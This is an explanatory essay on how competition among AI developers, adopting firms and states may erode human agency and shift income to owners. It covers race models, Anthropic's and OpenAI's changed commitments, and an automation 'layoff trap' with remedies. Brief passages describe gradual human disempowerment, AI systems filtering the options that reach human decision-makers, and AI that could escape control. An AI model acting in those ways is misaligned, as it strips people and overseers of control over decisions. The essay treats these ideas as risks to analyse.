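# Human agency and fair economic distribution when AI development is driven by competition

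## What are human agency and a fair share, and how could competition threaten them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people associate with human intelligence, such as writing, planning and programming. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. Many more firms and government offices pay to use those models, often for work that employees did before. Governments also believe that leading in AI brings their countries wealth and military strength. Developers, the firms that use their models, and governments all face rivals. Many economists, political theorists and AI researchers worry that this competition could leave most people with a smaller share of total income and less say over economic and political decisions, even though nobody intends it. Others think it would be more dangerous for one company or government to control the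 technology alone.

In December 2026, AI models already work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing part of the research there. An employer can therefore give them whole assignments, including some of the judgement that people used to exercise in doing them.

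### Agency and welfare

Human agency is people's effective ability, individually and collectively, to shape the decisions that govern their lives. A formal right is not enough if a person cannot use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there. An employee who may appeal against an automated decision is in much the same position if the manager who hears the appeal has no power to change the result.

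Agency also differs from welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Amartya Sen's *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, treats the two as separate ways of seeing a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for justice in dangerous places is worse off but is still exercising agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* points out that a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting chose to go without food. The United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, likewise defines agency to include goals that "may, or may not" make the person who holds them better off.

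People can be rich and still be powerless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for a loss of human influence that happens through many small replacements of people by AI, without a seizure of power. It describes a future of "relative disempowerment" in which people keep or increase their purchasing power, through investments or state payments, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. People can also have control over their lives but little wealth, like smallholders who govern their village's land and water but would go hungry after one bad harvest. Wealth and power do affect each other, since a woman who lives far from a polling station would find it easier to vote if she could afford a car.

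Asking people how much control they have is an obvious but not very reliable way to measure agency. UNDP surveyed people in 21 countries about how much control they feel over their lives now and how much they expect to have in five years, as AI becomes part of daily life. Older respondents expected to lose more control than younger ones. But these answers measure how people feel, and someone could mind a great deal after losing very little agency to AI. Someone could also lose a good deal of agency and not mind. Sen's term "adaptive preferences" describes how people in harsh circumstances stop wanting what they cannot expect to get, and then report that they are satisfied.

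Much of what matters in politics, such as holding an assembly, can't be done by one person. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, describes this collective side of agency in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members are decisive, which makes ten possible groups of three, all of them human. If AI systems take two of the five seats, only one of those ten groups still consists entirely of people. Moon and Boudreaux distinguish this from removing people from decisions, and from a less visible route in which all five people keep their seats and votes but AI systems select the options that reach them.

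Handing a task to a machine need not reduce anyone's agency. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They fear the point where no realistic way back remains, which people could reach while still prosperous. It also matters whose control is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as setting and getting goals, and adds that one must always specify who has it and at what level. For example, a mayor who uses AI to run a city more tightly has gained control, perhaps at the residents' expense.

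### Income, wealth and fairness

Income is what a person receives over a period, including wages, interest, rent, profits and state payments. Wealth is what a person owns at one moment, minus debts. National income divides into the labour share, which is paid for work, and the capital share, which goes to owners of capital. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the labour share in the United States has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

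A fall in that share matters more because ownership is very uneven. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half own 2 percent. Income is less concentrated, though the top tenth of earners still receive more than everyone else combined. If returns are proportional to ownership, then of every 100 euros that move from wages to owners worldwide, about 75 go to the richest tenth and 2 to the poorer half.

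The usual summary measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to almost 1, where one person in a large population has everything. It is the average difference between two people's incomes, divided by twice the average income:

G = (1 / 2n²μ) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here n is the number of people, xᵢ is the income of person i, μ is the average income, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each person paired with themself. Four people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 140 have an average income of 50 and an average difference of 50, so their Gini coefficient is 50 / (2 × 50) = 0.5. The labour share and the Gini coefficient can move separately. If everyone owned an equal slice of every company, the labour share could fall to zero while incomes became more equal.

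Whether these numbers are fair depends on the standard used. Sufficientarian standards require that everybody has enough. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey, 2023) contrasts sufficientarianism with limitarianism, the view that it is wrong for anyone to have too much. Egalitarian standards limit the gap between the richest and the poorest, however much each has. Another tradition, which goes back to Thomas Paine, would give each person an equal stake at the start of adult life, funded by a tax on wealth or inheritance, and accept much of the inequality that follows.

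These standards lead to different judgments about the case that AI makes most pressing. Suppose national income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60 to 35 percent. Wages rise from 60 to 70, and owners' income rises from 40 to 130. If those wages lift every household above the floor, a defender of sufficiency has no objection, but an egalitarian has a serious one. Someone who believes in equal stakes would want to know how the owners came to own what they own. Evidence that labour's share is shrinking is therefore not evidence that workers are getting poorer.

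### Three contests

People use "AI race" to describe three contests that differ in what the winner gets and what the competitors give up in order to win.

Frontier developers race to build more capable models because the leader attracts customers, investors and researchers. Under pressure, a company is tempted to save time on safety testing. Firms and public bodies also race to adopt AI. Firms do so to cut costs or speed up service, which puts jobs and human review of decisions at risk. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. This is a forecast, but the incentive is easy to see. A public body such as a tax office cannot go bankrupt, but it has a budget and a queue, and ministers will compare it with an office that has automated. States, with the United States and China in front, race for an economic and military lead,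 and their governments hesitate to pass rules that might slow their own companies.

The contests reinforce one another, since adopters' fees pay for the next model and fear of a foreign rival gives a government reason not to regulate developers or adopters. A remedy for one contest can still leave the others unaddressed. For example, a treaty on testing new models would not help loan officers whose bank has replaced them with AI.

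Expert opinion on racing is less one-sided than the public debate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 specialists, who answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. One risk was that competition among developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems (the definition did not cover adoption by ordinary firms). The experts who rated this risk gave it, on average, a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if institutions carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm was defined broadly enough to include any loss of more than 100 billion dollars. The figure for the concentration of power and wealth around AI was 18.0 percent, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely, so the study does not show which risk is worse. With practical,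 affordable countermeasures, the estimates fell to 7 percent for competition and 11 percent for concentration. The experts had to imagine these countermeasures for themselves, so the drop partly reflects their hopes for policy and is weak evidence about any particular law.

### Why competitors do what none of them wants

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others, so the chooser ignores it. A developer that delays a release to make it safer loses sales, while most of the safety benefit goes to the public. Saeri and colleagues see this as the central reason the companies best placed to reduce the risks have too little incentive to do so. Externalities can also be good. UNDP cites an estimate that American digital entrepreneurs of the late 1990s captured only about 7 percent of the additional value their new firms created. The rest went to other people, which is a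 strong argument for letting companies compete.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how competitors can also hurt themselves. Police question two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if both had kept silent. Two AI developers, A and B, might face a similar choice between testing a model for six months and releasing it at once. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the developer that gets them.

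| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A releases now** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by testing. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had tested. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or badly informed.

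The table covers only the two companies, but their competition can also help or harm other people. In the story, the police are glad that the suspects fail to cooperate with each other. Customers are glad when two sellers undercut each other, though both sellers would prefer high prices. A dilemma between companies may be very good for the public when they compete on price or quality, but it is bad when their race harms outsiders.

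Not every race has these payoffs. If a rushed release would damage the company that made it, so that releasing alone brought 2 instead of 4, each developer would prefer to test as long as it trusted the other to test too. Reassuring each developer that the other will test would then be enough to get both to test, but it isn't enough with the payoffs in the table.

A check on competition is something that changes what a competitor gains by racing and that the competitor cannot drop when it becomes a disadvantage. A public promise to be careful does neither. A tax or fine of 1.5 on early release does both. Releasing now would bring a company 2.5 if its rival tests and 0.5 if its rival releases, while testing would bring 3 or 1, so testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Legal liability and compulsory insurance, which Saeri and colleagues mention alongside regulation, work in the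 same way by making a company pay for the harm it causes. The law can also forbid untested releases outright. An agreement between A and B needs inspection and a penalty, because each would still gain 1 by breaking it. A single owner of both companies would add up the two payoffs and choose to test, for a total of 6, but would also have no competitor left, which might leave customers worse off.

### How money and control feed each other

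Income buys political influence, and that influence shapes the rules that determine income, above all taxes. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth of citizens in France and South Korea provide most of the money in political donations. It also reports that working-class people, who never held many seats in parliaments, hold fewer now than they did some decades ago. Effective income tax rates, it finds, rise through most of the population and then fall sharply for billionaires and people worth hundreds of millions. We would expect this pattern if money bought favourable rules, but it doesn't prove that donations were the cause.

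Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to AI. Companies that profit from replacing people will have the money and the motive to press for laws and public attitudes that favour replacement, and success will bring them more money. How far this loop goes depends on how much each round adds. Suppose a company can use each extra euro of income to obtain rules that bring in k more euros. The first euro eventually becomes 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. One euro therefore grows to a total of two if k is 0.5, but if k is 1 or more, nothing within the loop stops the growth. Researchers cannot work out k from figures on donations.

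The loop can also favour people with little money. In Europe and in North America and Oceania, taxes and transfers cut income gaps by more than 30 percent, and governments introduced them in countries where most adults could vote. Most of those voters could also withhold their labour and earned wages that the state wanted to tax, so a fall in the labour share could reduce people's control as well as their income.

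## Why do AI developers race, and what happens to their promises when they do?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two developers either tests its model or releases it immediately. Real developers can take more or less care, and most have several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race with both of these features.

### A race in which caution costs speed

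The model has n teams. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that everyone suffers.

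Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams do not mind who wins if e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. Starting from a common safety level s, a team thinks about giving up a small amount of safety, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability s either way and a rival's success costs the team e. The gain is therefore ε × se/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

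s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. Had both chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no disasters at all.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1, which means that the largest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution:

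| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes losing worse, so they take more risks to avoid it. Adding teams also increases the danger, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being reckless.

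Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can hope to win only by neglecting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, so closer races are more dangerous. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own.

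These results depend heavily on μ. When μ is high, meaning that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, the danger falls in every version of the model, and adding teams can even reduce it further. For example, if μ is 5, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five is rarely weak. So competition in the model is dangerous mainly when neglecting safety makes a team much faster.

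### Where the industry departs from the model

The race model has a single finish line, but the AI industry has so far had a series of them. A developer that falls behind can recover with its next system, which makes coming second less terrible. But one careful leader can't make everybody safe the way it can in the race model, because several companies' systems are in use at the same time. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human guidance, could bring back the single finish line if the first company to achieve it pulled permanently ahead.

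Developers also know more about each other than they once did. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where nobody knows anything was close to reality, because no one could tell how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores and outsiders rank the released models, though the unreleased ones remain secret. American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The most dangerous races in the model also have small and fairly visible leads.

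Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that caution can also help a company compete. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices win staff and customers, so rivals copy them. He asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He accepts that there is also a race to the bottom, and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. The blogger and AI critic Mowshowitz (2026) sees this acceleration as the problem in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as better practices, and he thinks even the best current practices fall far short. The two disagree about which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

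Finally, teams in the model get their capability by luck, while real developers get much of theirs by hiring researchers and buying computing power with investors' money. A race can therefore put pressure on promises about profits as well as safety. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, provide an example of each.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of helping people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

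In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the promise had an escape clause from the first version. That clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the clause considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to regulate.

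On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the danger was low, but the results did not show that the danger was high. Governments had moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness. The company also could not provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had judged the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, to be "currently not possible".

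Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, emphasizes pressure from rivals and describes it as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind, but it expected the race to get worse and was preparing for that.

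Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a distinction between what it will do regardless of others and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to keeping its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It had previously committed to protecting its models against theft by states at a later stage, but now makes this a recommendation to the industry. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals on which the company grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that passes the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. They must also review one, publicly or privately, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it.

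An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If all its close rivals can already make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it matches them. If a rival finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

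In the model, when all capabilities are public, the leading team is as careful as its lead allows, and the first of these commitments closely resembles that behaviour. Neither promise of delay covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is when a race does the most damage. Since April 2026 Anthropic has stated in the policy that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it promises only to consider doing so in those cases.

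This gap may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which it defines roughly as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company based this on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The promises to delay would apply only once Anthropic had such a model or was about to have one, and only if its rivals were clearly behind or all demonstrably careful.

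Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. As they see it, Anthropic had three options when it couldn't provide the safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they prefer. They also argue that the old rules gave the company a perverse incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since reaching one might trigger a costly pause.

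They still see real losses. A pause by a leading developer would have shown governments that the danger was serious, and a Risk Report that finds unacceptable risk but defends the release will be a weaker signal. Other companies may weaken their own policies and skip the new reporting. Anthropic, they write, will be "grading its own homework" for now. If the company really believes that only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation than it had before.

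Other critics are much harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the safety campaigner Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

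The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is a poor description of the February change, since Anthropic announced it and published its reasons. But Williams and Freund support part of the complaint by pointing out that many people took the old promise to be binding and the company didn't correct them. The signatures are good evidence of distrust but not evidence that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals', since the statement doesn't compare them.

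Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to better protect it against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. He wrote that no incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. So a developer can slow down without a binding promise to do so. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not see caution as purely harmful to the company, though a single morning's trading in a newly listed company is thin evidence.

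Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. A company that cares about safety but also fears its rivals would behave this way, accepting more restraint under a rule for everyone than it will take on alone.

### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, because building advanced AI was going to cost billions of dollars. The nonprofit controlled this company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Everything above the limits would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. If one of the first investors put in 10 million dollars and the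 investment earned 3 billion, the investor would receive 1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other 2 billion.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns was a promise about how extreme wealth would be distributed, much like the Windfall Clause, a later proposal for AI companies to pledge in advance a share of any enormous profits. Even if OpenAI had become very successful, the cap would have cost investors nothing unless AI brought in money on a scale that hardly any business ever has.

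Competition made the cap harder to keep. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI needed far more money for computing power, and its investors could back rivals without a cap instead. In October 2024 it raised 6.6 billion dollars on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In the spring of 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank led a funding round of up to 40 billion dollars, which could shrink to 20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI said that investors putting in this much money needed conventional shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when a single AI project looked likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong AI companies.

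OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The caps disappeared, and the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, worth roughly 130 billion dollars at the time, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

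Whether the public lost by this exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Imagine a company with one group of investors, each capped at 100 times their money, and ignore the foundation's right to extra shares. For every dollar invested, the table compares what the nonprofit would get under the cap with what it would get from a 26 percent stake:

| Value of the company per dollar invested | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
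|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $13 |
| $135 | $35 | $35 |
| $1,000 | $900 | $260 |

The foundation does better with shares than under the cap until the company is worth about 135 times the investment, and worse after that. OpenAI's actual caps varied, so its break-even point is different, but the pattern is the same. The new arrangement gives the foundation more in ordinary futures, but much less if AI comes to produce a large part of all income, which is the future the cap was designed for.

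The nonprofit kept control of the business, although OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit give it up. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, objected. So did the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charity law and could have sued to block the plan. OpenAI abandoned it in May 2025. The nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

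The attorneys general also set conditions before they let the recapitalisation proceed. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major governance changes. However, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the effect of these conditions depends largely on whether the same people will restrain a business they also direct.

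### Promises that held

Both companies named their rivals as a reason for the change, and their actions fit the race model. But a company that wants to drop an inconvenient promise has a strong incentive to blame its rivals, and competition was not the only pressure. Anthropic's tests were inconclusive, and OpenAI's investors would have wanted unlimited returns even if it had no competitors. These two promises are also well known partly because the companies abandoned them, so we cannot use them to estimate how often developers keep their word.

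Developers did keep some promises. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as its first policy required for models of that capability, and has kept them since. It describes their cost as reasonable. But in the same month it narrowed the security part of the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before the deadline. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and the evaluators have started work.

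Anthropic's safety policy, the first of its kind, also spread to other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of these frameworks into law, so developers in those places can no longer drop those parts just because a competitor has. None of these measures required a company to stop while its rivals carried on.

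Keeping the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI was harder, because investors had wanted a simpler company. The attorneys general are the most likely reason OpenAI kept that promise but not its profit cap. They could sue OpenAI over control of a charity's assets, and the company could not avoid their oversight by finding another investor.

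## Can competing firms automate more than is good for all of them?

When a firm replaces some of its employees with AI, it saves their wages. Those people then have less to spend, but the firm shares the resulting loss of sales with its competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which this leads firms to automate so much that their own profits suffer. Every firm in the model can see that layoffs reduce sales across the industry, but each still does best by going ahead with them.

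### A loss that falls mostly on rivals

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. At first, people do all of each firm's tasks for a wage of w per task. AI can do a task for a lower cost, c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to integrate. Once a firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k measures how difficult AI is to introduce.

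People who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their lost wages, through new jobs or state payments. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on this industry's products, while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on them. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the industry by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All the firms produce the same amount and charge the same price, so each receives an equal share of customers' spending. The firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

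A firm goes on automating until the next task brings it no gain, which happens when s = kα + ℓ/N. If the firms decided together and wanted the highest total profit, they would count the whole loss, ℓ, and stop earlier. This gives two rates of automation and a gap between them:

competitive rate = (s − ℓ/N) / k

jointly best rate = (s − ℓ) / k

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

If a formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the rate is 0 or 100 percent.

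Suppose there are ten firms, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.4 per task, so s is 0.6. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30 percent of lost wages, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. If k is 1, each firm automates 0.6 − 0.35/10, or 56.5 percent, of its tasks. Their combined profit would be highest if each automated 0.6 − 0.35, or 25 percent.

When all firms choose the same automation rate α, automation changes profit per task by (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2. At 25 percent, the jointly best rate, each firm gains 0.031 per task. At 56.5 percent, each firm loses 0.018 per task, so all ten would have been better off without AI. Workers lose much more at that rate, as their total income, including what they recover, falls by about 40 percent, compared with 17.5 percent at the jointly best rate.

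A single firm can't escape by holding back. The table shows how one firm's profit per task compares with its profit if nobody had automated:

| | The other nine automate 25% | The other nine automate 56.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 25%** | +0.031 | −0.068 |
| **This firm automates 56.5%** | +0.081 | −0.018 |

Automating more earns the firm an extra 0.05 whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

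Firms end up worse off than they started only when the competitive rate of automation is more than twice the jointly best one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use an illustration in which AI costs 0.3 and the number of firms is very large. With k at 1, the formulas give a competitive rate of 70 percent and a jointly best rate of 35 percent. Because the first is exactly double the second, the firms make the same profit as if they had not used AI. They miss out on the whole possible gain but lose nothing, while their workers do lose.

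### Why monopoly closes the gap and better AI widens it

A monopolist has no rivals to bear the loss, so the two formulas are the same when N = 1. In the example, the monopolist automates 25 percent of its tasks. Two firms would automate 42.5 percent and three about 48 percent, so much of the gap appears with the first few competitors.

This is a narrow argument for monopoly. Each firm in the basic model produces a fixed amount, so a monopolist cannot produce less and charge more, which is the usual fear about monopolies. The argument also depends on the monopolist's former employees being important customers of its industry. A company that makes mining equipment could dismiss its whole staff with no noticeable change in sales.

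AI can improve by becoming cheaper or by getting more done. If it becomes cheaper, s rises, and both rates rise equally, so the gap between them stays the same until one reaches 100 percent. But if AI also produces more per task than a person, a firm that automates faster than its rivals can take some of their customers. Since every firm tries this, market shares stay the same, and the firms all automate more without gaining customers from each other. Suppose AI produces 20 percent more per task, and customers other than the industry's own workers spend 0.7 per task. The competitive rate then rises from 56.5 to about 71 percent, while the rate that is best for joint profits remains 25 percent.

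Those profits do not include the benefit to customers. The firms make more goods for the same amount of spending, so prices fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this and do not claim that better AI makes society poorer overall.

### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies by whether they bring the competitive rate down to the jointly best one. In the example with ten firms, the results are as follows:

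| Remedy | Competitive rate | Jointly best rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 25% | 31.5 |
| Retraining raises recovered wages from 30 to 60% | 58% | 40% | 18 |
| Universal basic income | 56.5% | 25% | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits | 56.5% | 25% | 31.5 |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 55.5% | 25% | 30.5 |
| Five of the ten firms agree to act as one | 42.5% (those five) | 25% | 17.5 |
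| Automation tax of 0.315 per task | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Retraining makes layoffs less harmful, which raises the rate of automation that is best for the firms as a group. If displaced workers recovered all their lost income (η = 1), the gap would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the gap would reverse, and firms would automate too little because each would ignore most of the extra sales its automation brought to the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this is the usual case.

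A universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions, goes equally to people who have kept their jobs and people who have lost them. It adds the same amount to sales however many tasks a firm automates, so it gives the firm no reason to stop earlier. It still protects people's incomes, and therefore firms' sales. Payments only to people who lose their jobs would count as recovered wages and narrow the gap.

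A proportional tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, since a firm that keeps 75 cents of every euro still wants the largest profit it can get. Sharing profits with workers narrows the gap a little, because workers spend some of the money in the industry. But even if they received all the profits, the gap would still be 28.6 points. Firms also wouldn't share profits voluntarily to increase sales, because a firm that gave its workers one more euro would get back about 5 cents.

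Bargaining does not close the gap. Workers can demand severance pay from their own employer, which narrows the gap by replacing part of their lost income, but the firms that lose sales take no part in those negotiations. An agreement among firms would have to include all ten firms to close the gap, and each could gain by leaving it. Firms also find it hard to check how many tasks a rival has automated.

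That leaves the automation tax, which charges a firm for the harm to others each time it moves a task from a person to a machine. The firm already bears 0.035 of the 0.35 loss, so the tax is the remaining 0.315. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the principle in 1920. If the government returned the revenue to firms in equal amounts, each would earn 0.031 per task, the same as if they had cooperated. The government could also spend the money on retraining. If that raised the share of wages that displaced workers recover to 60 percent, the tax needed would fall to 0.18.

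In the example, a tax at half the correct rate would still recover three-quarters of the lost profit, because the loss grows with the square of the gap. But the tax office would have to find out which tasks a firm had moved to machines, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records, and firms might move work abroad to avoid the tax. The rate would have to be higher if AI were more productive than people, because the tax would also have to offset the incentive to take rivals' customers by automating. If AI produced 20 percent more than people, the rate would be about 0.51.

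If AI becomes so cheap that automating everything also maximizes firms' joint profits, the automation tax is no longer needed. The remaining problem is that wages have disappeared and the owners have the money. A UBI and a tax on profits did not reduce excess automation, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend them for this situation, with the tax funding the UBI.

### Does the lost spending come back?

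The model covers one industry in one period, and any spending that leaves the industry is lost. In a whole economy that spending may return, because the 0.4 that a firm pays for AI is income for somebody, and so is any extra profit. An economist would therefore want to see the argument made in a general equilibrium model, in which all markets adjust to one another.

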